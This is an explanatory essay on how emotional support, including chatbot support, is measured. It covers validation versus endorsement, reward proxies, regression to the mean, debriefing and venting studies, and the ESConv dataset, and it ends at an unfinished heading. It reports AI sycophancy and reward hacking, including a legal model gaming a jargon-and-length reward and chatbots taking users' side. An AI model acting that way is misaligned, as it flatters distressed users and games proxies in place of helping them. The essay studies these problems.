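# Measuring the success of emotional support beyond immediate mood change

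## What a measure of emotional support can record

Emotional support means listening to someone who is upset, comforting them, and sometimes advising them on what to do next. It comes from friends, relatives, volunteers and therapists, and increasingly from chatbots built on large language models. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of US adults use such models for mental health support. Researchers and companies mostly judge support by how the recipient feels when the conversation ends, because that takes one question and no follow-up. But mood is only one part of whether the conversation helped, and other measures can record other parts.

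Suppose a man who has quarrelled with his sister tells a chatbot that she cancelled a visit at the last minute. He is sure she did it to spite him, and he is thinking of skipping her birthday party. The chatbot might reply, "That's awful, and of course you're furious. She clearly has no respect for your time. I'd skip the party too." Or it might reply, "That hurts, especially after you'd cleared the weekend for her. Did she say why she cancelled?"

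If he rated his distress from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, using the scale in ESConv (a dataset of support chats between crowdworkers), either reply could plausibly take him from 4 to 3. Both acknowledge that he is hurt and give him ten minutes of attention. The first may even do slightly better, since few people enjoy a question about their own story while they're angry. A week later, he may have missed the party if he received the first reply, while the second may have led him to call her and learn that her child was ill, or that he was right about her all along. The distress ratings would not record these different outcomes.

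### Outcomes, raters and timing

At least eight things about such a conversation are worth recording, and they come due at different times.

| Outcome | What the rater records | Who can rate it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary distress | How intense the negative emotion is right now | Seeker, simulated user | Each turn, end of chat |
| Satisfaction with the supporter | Stars, helpfulness, wish to talk again | Seeker, or an outsider reading the chat | End of chat |
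| Understanding of the problem | Whether the seeker can explain what happened, including the other side | Seeker, observer, judge model | End of chat, better some days later |
| Later behaviour | Whether the seeker rang, apologised, left, took the advice | Seeker, or someone who saw it | Days to weeks |
| Wellbeing | Questionnaires on satisfaction, mood, functioning or relationships | Seeker | Weeks |
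| Symptoms | Clinical scales for depression, anxiety or insomnia | Seeker, clinician | Weeks |
| Ties to other people | Loneliness, time with friends, the state of a relationship | Seeker, sometimes a friend or partner | Weeks to months |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot to feel all right, with distress when it is unavailable | Seeker, with usage logs as a rough hint | Weeks to months |

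Wellbeing is the easiest of these to confuse with mood. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word for how far an interaction supports someone's functioning and life over the longer run. They point out that this can differ from feeling good; for example, an athlete in hard training is uncomfortable but doing well. Their chat example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it over several weeks delays an honest look at the situation, and rating replies one at a time can't detect that delay.

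Who rates the support matters about as much as when they rate it. Only the seeker knows how he feels, but he is poorly placed to notice when the chatbot agrees with a mistake of his. An observer, whether a crowdworker or a clinician, can read the transcript and judge what the replies did, but can't tell how the seeker slept afterwards. A judge model is a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. It can score thousands of transcripts at little cost, but it may miss the same problems as the model under test. A simulated user is a language model that plays the upset person. It can report a mood after every turn, which is useful for training, but it has no relationships or later life in which to measure the effects of support.

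### Emotional validation and endorsement

The two replies to the man differ in a way that the everyday use of "validation" obscures. Emotional validation means telling people that their feelings are understandable. Endorsement means agreeing with their account of what happened, who is to blame or what to do. Chi and colleagues wrote a scoring guide with sample sentences for each. "Given how that unfolded, it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" is validation, and it would still be true if the sister had a good excuse. "They clearly don't respect you" is endorsement because it states another person's motive as fact, though the chatbot has heard only one side. A reply can also combine validation with reframing, which means offering another way to see the situation. The reply that asks why she cancelled does a little of both.

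A reply can endorse the user's side without explicitly saying "you're right". *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) instructs its judge model to count a reply as affirming the user if it takes their side in a conflict, even if it only adopts their framing sympathetically. It also tells the judge not to mistake criticism of the partner, friend or parent in the story for criticism of the user. By that standard, "what a rotten thing for her to do" is an endorsement, even though it recommends nothing.

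In practice, comfort and agreement are almost unrelated. Chi and colleagues had the model GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judge models scored the replies. Endorsement was almost uncorrelated with soothing (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Both roles made the replies more soothing than the default, the friend by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) and the therapist by 0.48. But the friend role also increased endorsement (+0.21) and reduced reframing, while the therapist role reduced endorsement (−0.10) and increased reframing.

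So readers can infer almost nothing from a warm tone about whether a reply has taken sides, and they aren't good at detecting it in other ways. When 94 US adults rated a sample of these replies, their majority votes identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. They also rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. These raters were reading replies to strangers, and someone involved in the quarrel would hardly do better. Even the two annotators, who agreed well on soothing (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), agreed much less on endorsement (0.40).

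### Reward and proxy

The choice of measure matters more when it is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same message, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) uses a method that subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the two replies to the man are the whole group and the reward is the drop in his distress, which is 1.1 points for the agreeing reply and 1.0 for the questioning one. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the agreeing reply gets +1 and the questioning one gets −1. A gap of a full point would have produced the same scores. A slight advantage for agreeing is therefore enough to teach the model to agree, if it recurs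 across many conversations.

The drop in distress is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome that matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for what developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward they can compute. In its account, training favours the worse of two replies when $\tilde{r}$ ranks them in the opposite order from $r^*$. Early on this may hardly show, because replies that score well mostly are better. A model that learns to stop lecturing upset people, for example, improves on both. Once it has made those gains, the remaining ways to raise the score don't improve the outcome. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper includes sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, among the superficial traits that grow this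 way.

Sahoo and Shenk deliberately produced a clear case of this in law. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on citations, jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7%. It is hard to tell whether the model also got worse at law, because it answered only about 35 of 320 test questions. The answer was supposed to come last, and most replies hit the length limit before reaching it. The reward gave no credit for including an answer. A reward based on distress ratings likewise gives no credit for asking what the sister said, unless asking happens to soothe.

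### Why a fall in distress may not be the supporter's doing

Apart from training, some of the fall in the man's rating from 4 to 3 might have happened without support. The pre-post change is the difference between a rating before a conversation and the same rating after it, and several things besides support affect it.

The least intuitive reason that ratings improve after support is regression to the mean. People look for support on bad days, so their first rating reflects their usual level plus whatever made that moment worse, including a careless click. Only part of that difference remains at the second rating, so the group's average moves back towards normal whatever anyone does in between. *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care* (Morton and Torgerson, 2003) retells the story of flight instructors who saw that trainees landed badly after being praised for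 a good landing. The instructors concluded that praise made trainees complacent, but an unusually good landing tends to be followed by a more ordinary one with or without praise.

The drift grows with the distance of the first rating from the average, and it shrinks as the two ratings correlate more closely. If both occasions have the same average and spread:

expected second rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

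If the usual distress rating is 2.5, people seek help at 4.0, and ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.5, the expected second rating is 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.25, a fall of 0.75 points without any help. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. *Effectiveness of Emotion-Focused Therapy for Self-Criticism*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), cites a median of 0.59 across 811 studies, which would put the second rating at about 3.4. Two ratings ten minutes apart probably correlate more strongly than that. At a correlation of 0.8, the expected fall would still be 0.3 points.

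Mood can also improve as time passes, because anger cools or the sister sends a message. This should have little effect in ten minutes and more over the weeks of a therapy trial, though even there it may not be the main cause of improvement. In *Not just spontaneous remission*, Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026) followed 8,744 patients of an internet psychiatry clinic in Stockholm from self-referral to the start of treatment. In the depression group, scores fell over that period from 25.5 to 23.1 on a scale that runs to 54. The length of the wait accounted for only about a fifth of the fall, and it isn't clear from the data what caused the rest. Patients may overstate their symptoms while asking for help, answer more negatively the first time they see a questionnaire, or feel real relief after meeting a clinician. A ten-minute chat is too short for slow recovery, but an overly negative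 first answer can distort its results just as easily. Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a standard amount, because one of the clinic's two social anxiety questionnaires showed no fall.

People may also inflate their ratings to please the supporter or the researcher. Psychologists have worried about this since Martin Orne described the "good subject", who works out what the researcher hopes to find and supplies it. The problem seems smaller in online studies than they feared. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, recruited 2,252 people and told some of them what result the researchers expected. This changed what participants believed about the study but had no detectable effect on what they did. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of in-person studies, had found a small effect of 0.21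 standard deviations. These findings may not apply to ratings of emotional support, because participants in the three experiments were not rating someone who had just helped them, and gratitude to a supporter is a different motive from wanting to help a researcher.

### Control groups and effect sizes

A control group corrects for most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to receive support, no support, or a different activity, and everyone rates their distress at the same two times. Regression and cooling off then affect both groups alike, but courtesy towards the supporter affects only the supported group unless the control activity also includes a friendly partner. Suppose distress falls from 4.0 to 3.25 in the control group and from 4.0 to 2.9 in the supported group. The pre-post change with support is 1.1 points, of which the support accounts for 0.35.

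To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation of the ratings. This gives a standardised effect size, labelled d or, with a correction for small samples, g. If the standard deviation here is 1, the support has an effect size of 0.35. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but according to *Do Patients' Symptoms and Interpersonal Problems Improve in Psychotherapeutic Hospital Treatment*, those labels are meant for differences between groups. If they were applied to pre-post change, the same support would appear to have a very large effect of 1.1, and regression alone would produce an effect of 0.75, just below the threshold for large.

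*Work-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for common mental disorders* (Finnes, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 studies of people on sick leave and found a large improvement in symptoms from before to after treatment, but only a small advantage over control groups. Some of those control groups received other treatments instead of being on a waiting list, so the small advantage may understate the gain over no treatment. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* found that control groups across 280 trials improved by 0.51 standard deviations on average, with less improvement on waiting lists (0.37) than with usual care (0.64). If a chatbot study without a control group reports that depression improved by half a standard deviation, that is roughly the improvement people show without the chatbot.

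A control group cannot make up for a poorly chosen outcome. If a trial randomly assigned a thousand angry siblings to receive either the agreeing reply or no reply, and measured their distress ten minutes later, it would probably show a real reduction in distress from the agreeing reply, but not whether the reply helped them in the longer term.

### The validation-only supporter

That imaginary trial suggests testing any measure by scoring a validation-only supporter, one that only comforts and agrees. Such a supporter would tell the man that his anger makes sense, that his sister was in the wrong and that skipping the party is fair, and it would tell the sister the same about him. If it scores close to the top, training on that measure does not reward a model for learning to do anything more.

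The test is only worth running against a supporter who agrees politely and with mild warmth, because people rate gushing replies lower. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read replies to workplace and personal conflicts at five levels of validation, from critical to glorifying. Trust and perceived competence peaked in the middle.

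It should do very well on momentary distress and nearly as well on satisfaction. It can improve the man's understanding of the quarrel only by luck. Its effects on what he does next, on his ties to his sister and on his dependence on the chatbot are harder to predict. Without data, one can argue either way, since a man who feels heard may calm down enough to ring her without prompting.

A low score for this supporter doesn't by itself show that a measure works, since a useless rubric that penalised every kind word would also score it at zero. Agreement is also sometimes deserved. Chi and colleagues note that moral agreement can be appropriate for someone who has been treated unfairly, and the sister may really have cancelled out of spite.

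## Trauma debriefing and venting, where relief and recovery came apart

Researchers have tested psychological debriefing, one kind of emotional support, in enough randomised trials to compare what people thought of it with how they fared months later. Debriefing is a single session, usually held within days of an accident, assault or disaster. It is meant to ease distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which flashbacks, nightmares and constant alertness persist long after the danger has passed. It began as a way to keep up soldiers' morale after combat and spread to civilian life in the 1980s. It was compulsory for some British police officers, and for bank employees in Britain and Australia.

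Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, list the seven stages of a standard session. The debriefer introduces the session, asks what happened, what the person thought and what they felt, explains that such reactions are normal, discusses the future and ends the session. Explaining that the reactions are normal is emotional validation. The detailed retelling goes beyond validation, but the procedure doesn't require the debriefer to endorse anyone's view of who was to blame, so debriefing trials are better evidence about comfort than about agreement.

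### Helpful sessions, unchanged symptoms

*Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) followed 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section, forceps or vacuum extraction at a Melbourne maternity hospital. All of them received a pamphlet on where to find help, and half were also offered up to an hour with a midwife to discuss whatever concerned them. Six months later, 917 women returned a postal questionnaire. Of the debriefed women who rated their session, 94% called it helpful or very helpful. But 17% of the debriefed group scored as probably depressed, compared with 14% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth* (Small, Lumley and Toomey, 2006) found similar rates in the two groups four to six years after the births, 15.9% with debriefing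 and 16.7% without.

The women gave their satisfaction ratings in the same six-month questionnaire as the depression scale, so asking about satisfaction later doesn't make it a measure of recovery. A woman who feels better by then may credit the midwife with an improvement that would have come anyway. The session may also have helped her with something the scale doesn't measure, such as understanding why the doctors had to operate.

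Rose and colleagues gathered 15 randomised trials of single-session debriefing, including the Melbourne trial, nine of which were similar enough to use in their statistical comparisons. Debriefed people reported slightly worse PTSD symptoms than control groups at every follow-up. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations at one to four months, 0.26 at six to 13 months and 0.17 at three years. Only the middle figure was distinguishable from zero, and only barely, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) of 0.01 to 0.50. In one trial of burns patients, the odds of PTSD at 13 months were 2.5 times as high after debriefing. But the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns to begin with, and the two groups lost people to follow-up at different rates.

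Most of the trials were of poor quality, but Rose and colleagues thought the results clear enough to conclude that compulsory debriefing should stop. They also warned against accepting clients' satisfaction as a substitute for evidence. They describe a Dutch trial that assigned 236 people to an emotional debriefing, an educational one or neither. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them, so a debriefer who saw only their own clients would have seen improvement whether or not the debriefing helped.

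In *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed people for longer than any earlier study had. Their trial began with 106 patients admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. A researcher spent about an hour with each patient in the debriefing group, mostly within two days of the accident. They went over the accident in detail, and the researcher encouraged the patient to express emotion and discussed how the patient had perceived the accident. The control group had no session. After three years, the team reassessed 61 of the patients, 30 of whom had received debriefing.

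Post-traumatic symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups as a whole. But among the patients who started with the most intrusive memories and avoidance, those in the debriefing group still had symptoms, while those in the control group had recovered to about the level of everyone else. Debriefing was supposed to protect these high scorers, but there were only 17 of them. The debriefing group also reported more psychiatric symptoms in general, more pain and more financial trouble. An hour's conversation seems unlikely to cause pain or financial trouble, and the debriefing group had started with worse injuries to their arms and legs. Mayou and colleagues adjusted for this, and the differences they retested remained, some only marginally. With 61 people, a chance imbalance between the groups is still hard to rule out.

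Explanations for any harm from debriefing are speculative. Mayou and colleagues suggest that early retelling may disrupt normal recovery or make people brood. Rose and colleagues add that a single vivid retelling may revive distress without giving it time to fade, as it does over repeated sessions of exposure therapy. Hearing about possible symptoms may also lead people to expect them. Timing could matter too. In one trial, people debriefed within ten hours had much milder symptoms than people debriefed after two days, but the trial had no group without debriefing.

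Later assessments have not supported single-session debriefing. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* classes it as having no research support and potentially harmful. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefit from programmes of several sessions, but the evidence was weak and they advised against offering these programmes to everyone exposed to a trauma.

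### Listeners who comforted and listeners who reframed

Debriefing rests partly on a popular belief that putting an upsetting event into words relieves the distress it caused. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews psychologist Bernard Rimé's work on what he calls the social sharing of emotion, meaning how people talk to others about things that moved or upset them. People talk about 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences, usually soon afterwards and with several listeners. If venting worked, shared experiences should trouble people less than secret ones, but a comparison found no difference. In other experiments, people talked to a researcher about an emotional event from their past. Talking had no detectable effect on recovery, yet they rated the session as more beneficial than control participants did.

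Rimé argues that an event stays upsetting as long as certain thoughts about it remain unchanged. The person may still want something the event blocked, hold an expectation it contradicted, or interpret it as they did at first. Retelling it to a comforting listener changes none of these, so remembering the event brings the feeling back. The comfort still soothes people, and they mistake that relief for recovery. On this account, the man whose sister cancelled her visit will be angry again each time he tells the story, because he still believes she did it out of spite. A listener who gets him to reconsider that belief is addressing the source of his anger.

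Nils and Rimé tested this with 89 people, each brought to the laboratory by a friend, partner or sibling who was studying psychology. Each participant watched a film of nearly ten minutes about child prostitution, cruelty to livestock and Nazi concentration camps. The pair then talked for five to ten minutes while the student followed secret instructions. Some students showed empathy and understanding, and others stayed emotionally neutral. Half of each group also reframed the film, pointing out, for example, that such footage had helped to close the cattle markets and that people are also capable of great good. The rest gave no opinions. Participants filled in questionnaires right after the conversation and again two days later, when 81 of them returned and watched the film again.

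| Average rating | Comfort and reframing | Comfort only | Reframing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, right after the talk (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset by the film, second viewing (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to the listener, right after (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Closeness to the listener, two days later (1–7) | 6.05 | 6.40 | 6.15 | 6.00 |
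| Loneliness, right after (20–100) | 29.78 | 31.45 | 35.05 | 35.13 |
| Benefit of the talk, judged two days later (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

Reframing made the film less upsetting at both times, by about 0.6 standard deviations at the second viewing. Comfort made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but neither effect was detectable two days later. It also left them more upset by the film right after the talk, though this effect was no longer detectable at the second viewing. Comforted participants still tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial (4.51 against 3.96, short of the usual threshold for significance). One of the three questions used for that score was whether the talk had reduced their negative feelings, although by their own ratings comfort had not done so.

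The comfort-only listener in these studies most closely resembles a validation-only supporter, although the instructions ruled out giving opinions, and therefore endorsement. Such a supporter would have ranked last here on immediate distress, the measure on which one would expect it to do best. That result may be specific to the question, which asked people how upsetting the film was just after a sympathetic friend had invited them to dwell on it. Someone rating their general mood after a family quarrel might well answer differently. The gap between how upset people say they are and whether they say the talk helped applies more readily to other settings.

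The experiment has other limits. Participants watched a disturbing film rather than experiencing a loss of their own, and the reframing listeners passed on real news about what had happened since, so that information may explain part of the benefit. Earlier film studies also gave more support to talking without reframing. In two that Nils and Rimé describe, people who had talked about a film coped better with a second viewing than people who had only watched it. In a third, which compared types of listener, people who had talked to a challenging listener recovered better than people who hadn't talked at all, but those who had talked to a supportive listener did not.

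Lee and colleagues (2020), in *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts*, studied the question in online chat, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. They cued some participants to recount the upsetting details of a bad experience and others to reconstrue it by looking at it from a broader perspective. The reconstruing group felt less negative afterward and had a stronger sense of closure. This group also used "you" more often to mean people in general, as in "you can't always get what you want", which suggests that they saw their trouble as a common one.

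### Co-rumination

Over years of friendship, people can also become closer without recovering. *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (Rose, 2002) introduced the term co-rumination for the habit of discussing problems at length, returning to them, speculating about them and dwelling on how bad they feel. Among 608 school pupils, those who co-ruminated more had closer and better friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Measuring only the friendship would have made these conversations look successful.

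Questionnaires from a single occasion can't show whether co-rumination or depression came first, and unhappy teenagers have more to talk about. The link between the two is also small. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 66 studies of 27,794 children and young adults and found a correlation of 0.13, so co-rumination statistically accounts for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms.

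Studies that follow adolescents over time have had mixed results on whether co-rumination is linked to emotional problems. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021) used four years of data from 1,504 adolescents. When they co-ruminated more than was usual for them, they reported on average more depression and anxiety, but also more closeness to friends. Some reported only the increase in symptoms, and others only the increase in closeness. *More benefits than costs* (2025) found that when 510 Dutch adolescents co-ruminated more than usual, their friendship quality was higher but their depressive symptoms were not. Co-rumination did not predict later changes in either.

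Any harm probably comes from going over the same trouble repeatedly with someone (co-rumination), rather than from confiding itself. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discussed problems with, and how those conversations went. Pupils with more confidants had closer friendships, as did those who co-ruminated more with their confidants, but only co-rumination was associated with more symptoms. A chatbot is available to go over the same problem at any hour, so if people respond to it as they do to a friend, growing attached to it would be weak evidence that they are getting better.

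### The case for comfort

Comfort is valuable even when it doesn't help someone recover. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, the comforted participants scored about 4.5 points lower on loneliness, and feeling less alone for an evening is a benefit in itself. A friend who offers comfort repeatedly may do more good than a study of one conversation can detect.

Comfort may also have to come before reframing. Nils and Rimé argue that people who have just been upset cling to their own view of what happened and want to be understood, so a listener should comfort them early and reframe later. This is plausible, but their data give it little support. Comfort did not make reframing work any better, and the participants with cool, reframing listeners were the least upset at both times. But the participants had no stake in the film. Reframing someone's own quarrel is harder because it can imply that they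 were wrong, and they may not accept that from a listener who has shown no sympathy. A score that combines the two can't show whether comfort has to come first, which is one reason to rate comfort, reframing and endorsement separately, as Chi and colleagues' rubric does for model replies.

Debriefing is an unusual form of human support. A stranger arrives on a schedule and asks a shaken person to relive the event, whereas a friend can wait for them to bring it up and can call again next week. Mayou and colleagues still favour immediate support and practical help after an accident, and Rose and colleagues suggest it might be safer to let the person lead the telling. The Melbourne sessions were fairly close to that, with a sympathetic midwife and topics that depended on each woman's concerns, but they were no better than the pamphlet alone at preventing depression.

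## ESConv's distress ratings and star scores

The researchers who tested debriefing followed up months later, but people who build support chatbots have mostly used ratings that seekers gave within minutes. Much of their work uses ESConv, a collection of support chats that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. They wanted examples of good support for chatbots to imitate, but existing collections, mostly from social media and online forums, held single replies or very short exchanges by untrained people. So they paid crowdworkers to chat in pairs, with one describing a problem and the other supporting them. Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training tutorial. The chats averaged 23 minutes and 30 messages, and the most common topics were depression, trouble at work and break-ups.

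### What the seekers rated

Before the chat, each seeker chose a problem and an emotion from a list, described the situation, and rated the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 5. They rated it again at the end, and the average intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14.

After every two messages from the supporter, the seeker answered the question "Do those messages help you feel better?" with one to five stars. Of the 6,213 star scores, 80.5% were fours or fives and 71 were ones, for a mean of about 4.26. Liu and colleagues also split each chat into three phases and found that the average rose from 4.03 to 4.30 to 4.44. The question is about mood, though they describe the stars as a helpfulness score. A seeker could reasonably use the stars to rate their own distress, the supporter, or both.

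After the chat, seekers also rated the supporter's empathy and understanding, and how relevant the messages were to the topic. *FADO* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 82% of these ratings were fours or fives. Supporters rated how much detail the seeker gave. None of the ratings covered whether the seeker understood the problem better or intended to act on it.

### How the filters affected the averages

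Liu and colleagues write that the fall in intensity shows the support was effective. But the averages cover only the 1,053 conversations they kept out of the 2,472 they collected. Throwing out bad conversations is sensible when building a set of good examples, but it is a problem when the averages of the rest are used as evidence that the support worked.

They first removed conversations that the seeker hadn't finished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. Seekers could leave if they found the supporter useless, so this step probably removed many of the worst conversations. It may also explain some of the rise in stars from phase to phase, since seekers were more likely to stay to the end if the chat was going well.

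A program then checked the rest. The supporter had to meet at least three of four criteria:

- an empathy rating of at least 3
- a relevance rating of at least 4
- messages averaging at least eight words
- a fall of at least one point in the seeker's distress

The seeker's messages had to average at least six words. When a seeker skipped the final survey, Liu and colleagues kept the conversation only if the last two star scores were both above four. So they selected conversations partly on the same two measures they later reported.

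They picked these thresholds by comparing versions of the rule with the judgements of three trained annotators, who had read 100 conversations and decided which ones gave effective support. The chosen version agreed moderately well with the annotators (average kappa 0.576). Requiring a two-point fall in distress lowered the agreement to 0.519. The annotators apparently thought some conversations were effective even though the seeker reported only a little relief.

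Because three criteria were enough, a conversation could qualify without any improvement in distress, and 130 did. Liu and colleagues reviewed them and concluded that most of these seekers had misread the scale and thought a high number meant they felt good. The team revised the intensity ratings, using the seekers' written comments and star scores as a guide, and kept about 120 of the conversations (92%).

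Their explanation is convincing for someone who gave five stars, wrote a warm comment and whose distress rating went from 2 to 4, but less so for someone who gave five stars and stayed at 4. The Melbourne debriefing trial found a similar gap between how helpful people called the support and how they fared. If researchers use star scores to correct distress ratings, they remove such cases and make the two measures agree more closely than they did in the seekers' own answers.

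The revisions can't have created the whole fall in distress. Even if all 120 seekers whose ratings were revised really had no improvement, and their revised ratings show an average improvement, the mean fall without the revisions would still be about 1.7 points. But the revisions and filters left very few failures in the dataset. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, found that none of the seekers who started at 5 ended at 5.

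### What else could explain the fall

Liu and colleagues had no control group and didn't contact the seekers again. Regression to the mean would lower a starting average of 4.04 somewhat, though probably not by 1.9 points in 23 minutes. The rest of the drop could come from the supporter's skill, from writing the problem down, from having anyone at all to talk to, or from seekers giving a lower rating to be polite.

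About a quarter of the seekers (24.8%) described a past problem instead of a current one, which makes their first rating hard to interpret. If someone recalling an old break-up rated how bad it had been at the time, and then rated how they felt after the chat, the difference would include months or years of ordinary recovery.

The seekers and supporters were also doing a paid task, and some of the conversations reflect this. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) describes a manual review of ESConv that kept 400 conversations. The reviewers dropped chats that were off topic, full of jokes, or largely about the crowdwork site. They also deleted lines in which one worker reminded the other to take the survey or said they needed to chat a bit longer before finishing. A friendly reminder from a fellow worker gives the seeker some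 reason to rate that worker generously.

### Comforting instead of insight

Liu and colleagues based their tutorial on the psychologist Clara Hill's three-stage model of helping. In exploration, the helper finds out what the problem is. In insight, the helper leads the person to a new understanding of themselves. In action, they decide together what to do. Liu and colleagues kept exploration and action but replaced insight with comforting, because insight usually means reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour, which they considered difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. They also left out a skill Hill calls challenging, which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person hasn't noticed or doesn't want to give up.

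This was a reasonable precaution with crowdworkers who had only taken an online tutorial, but it limits what a model can learn from the data. Insight and challenging are close to reframing, and in Nils and Rimé's film experiment, the listeners who reframed, rather than those who comforted, made a difference two days later.

Before each message, the supporter had to choose a strategy from a list of eight, and those choices became labels in the dataset. Questions make up 20.9% of the messages, affirmation and reassurance 16.1%, and suggestions 15.6%. The others are self-disclosure, reflection of feelings, information, restatement, and a leftover category that includes greetings. No label covers offering another way to see the situation, though supporters sometimes did this. *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues,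 2022) reprints a message that the supporter had labelled "information", in which they asked whether the seeker could reframe how they looked at their clients' money troubles.

ESConv's supporters did much more than validate feelings. They asked questions early and made suggestions later, and Liu and colleagues warn that comfort without any push towards action may not improve how the person feels. But the label "affirmation and reassurance" doesn't distinguish between emotional validation, encouragement and endorsement. In one conversation, a seeker's friends had been joking about the seeker's face, and the supporter replied that the seeker was surely very handsome and that the friends could just be jealous. The compliment was kind, but the supporter had never met the friends and was guessing at their motives.

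Models trained on ESConv learn this. To show how the training improved one model, Liu and colleagues print its chat with a person worn out by a friend who drinks all day. The person wonders about breaking off contact for a while. The model calls this a great idea and adds that it would do the same, and the person says they feel better. The model had asked whether the friend drinks at home or at work, but not whether the friend has anyone else or has tried to get help.

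In 100 comparisons, participants chatted with the trained model and with the same model before training. They preferred the trained model overall in 73 comparisons and the untrained one in 20, partly because the untrained model kept talking about itself. This is a fair test of which chatbot people like better, but participants did not rate their distress, so it can't show how much relief either model gave.

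### Planning for more stars

In 2022, two groups used the seekers' scores to teach models which strategy to choose. For each message, Peng and colleagues calculated a number from the change in the seeker's emotion (estimated by a separate model), the change in stars, and, at half weight, the ratings after the chat. Training pushed the model towards the human supporter's strategy when this number was positive and away from it otherwise. Where a seeker hadn't filled in the empathy and relevance ratings, Peng and colleagues used the average.

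With the scores, the model chose the same strategy as the human supporter 32.9% of the time, only slightly more often than the 31.2% without them. The model probably had little to learn from the scores, since distress had fallen in more than 88% of the training samples. Agreement with the human supporter is also an odd test for a method designed to steer models away from human choices that went badly.

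Cheng and colleagues went further with a system called MultiESC, which looks ahead before it chooses. For every possible strategy, it calculates

score = fit with the conversation so far + 0.7 × expected stars

The first term reflects how likely a human supporter would be to use the strategy at that point. For the second term, the system lists the six most probable strategy sequences for the next two rounds, predicts the star score for each, and weights each prediction by that sequence's probability. Cheng and colleagues describe this as planning for long-term effects, though two rounds take about three minutes at ESConv's pace.

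Cheng and colleagues trained the predictor on the star scores, but hardly any of the scores were 1, so it had almost no examples of support going badly. To make up for this, they generated 5,000 random sequences of strategies and gave them all a score of 1. Most of the predictor's examples of failure were therefore random sequences rather than exchanges with unhappy seekers. The predictor also evaluates a future message only by its strategy, so a reply that reassures the man that his anger makes sense and one that assures him his sister is selfish would both count as affirmation.

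Four graduate students then played the seekers from 128 ESConv conversations and compared MultiESC with a version that didn't look ahead. They preferred the full system for exploring the problem (46.9% to 28.9%) and, less certainly, for its suggestions (44.5% to 30.5%). They saw no clear difference in empathy (35.9% to 39.1%). So planning for more stars led the model to ask and advise more but not to comfort more, which is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that seekers give stars only for comfort. Human supporters usually ask questions before they advise, while random sequences follow no order, so the predictor may have learned only to score the usual order higher. The students were also acting, so a probing question didn't burden them.

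Cheng and colleagues also report that looking ahead raised the feedback score from 3.36 to 3.85. Those scores came from a predictor like the one MultiESC uses to choose its strategies, not from seekers, so a higher score mostly confirms that the planning works as designed.

### Ratings without seekers

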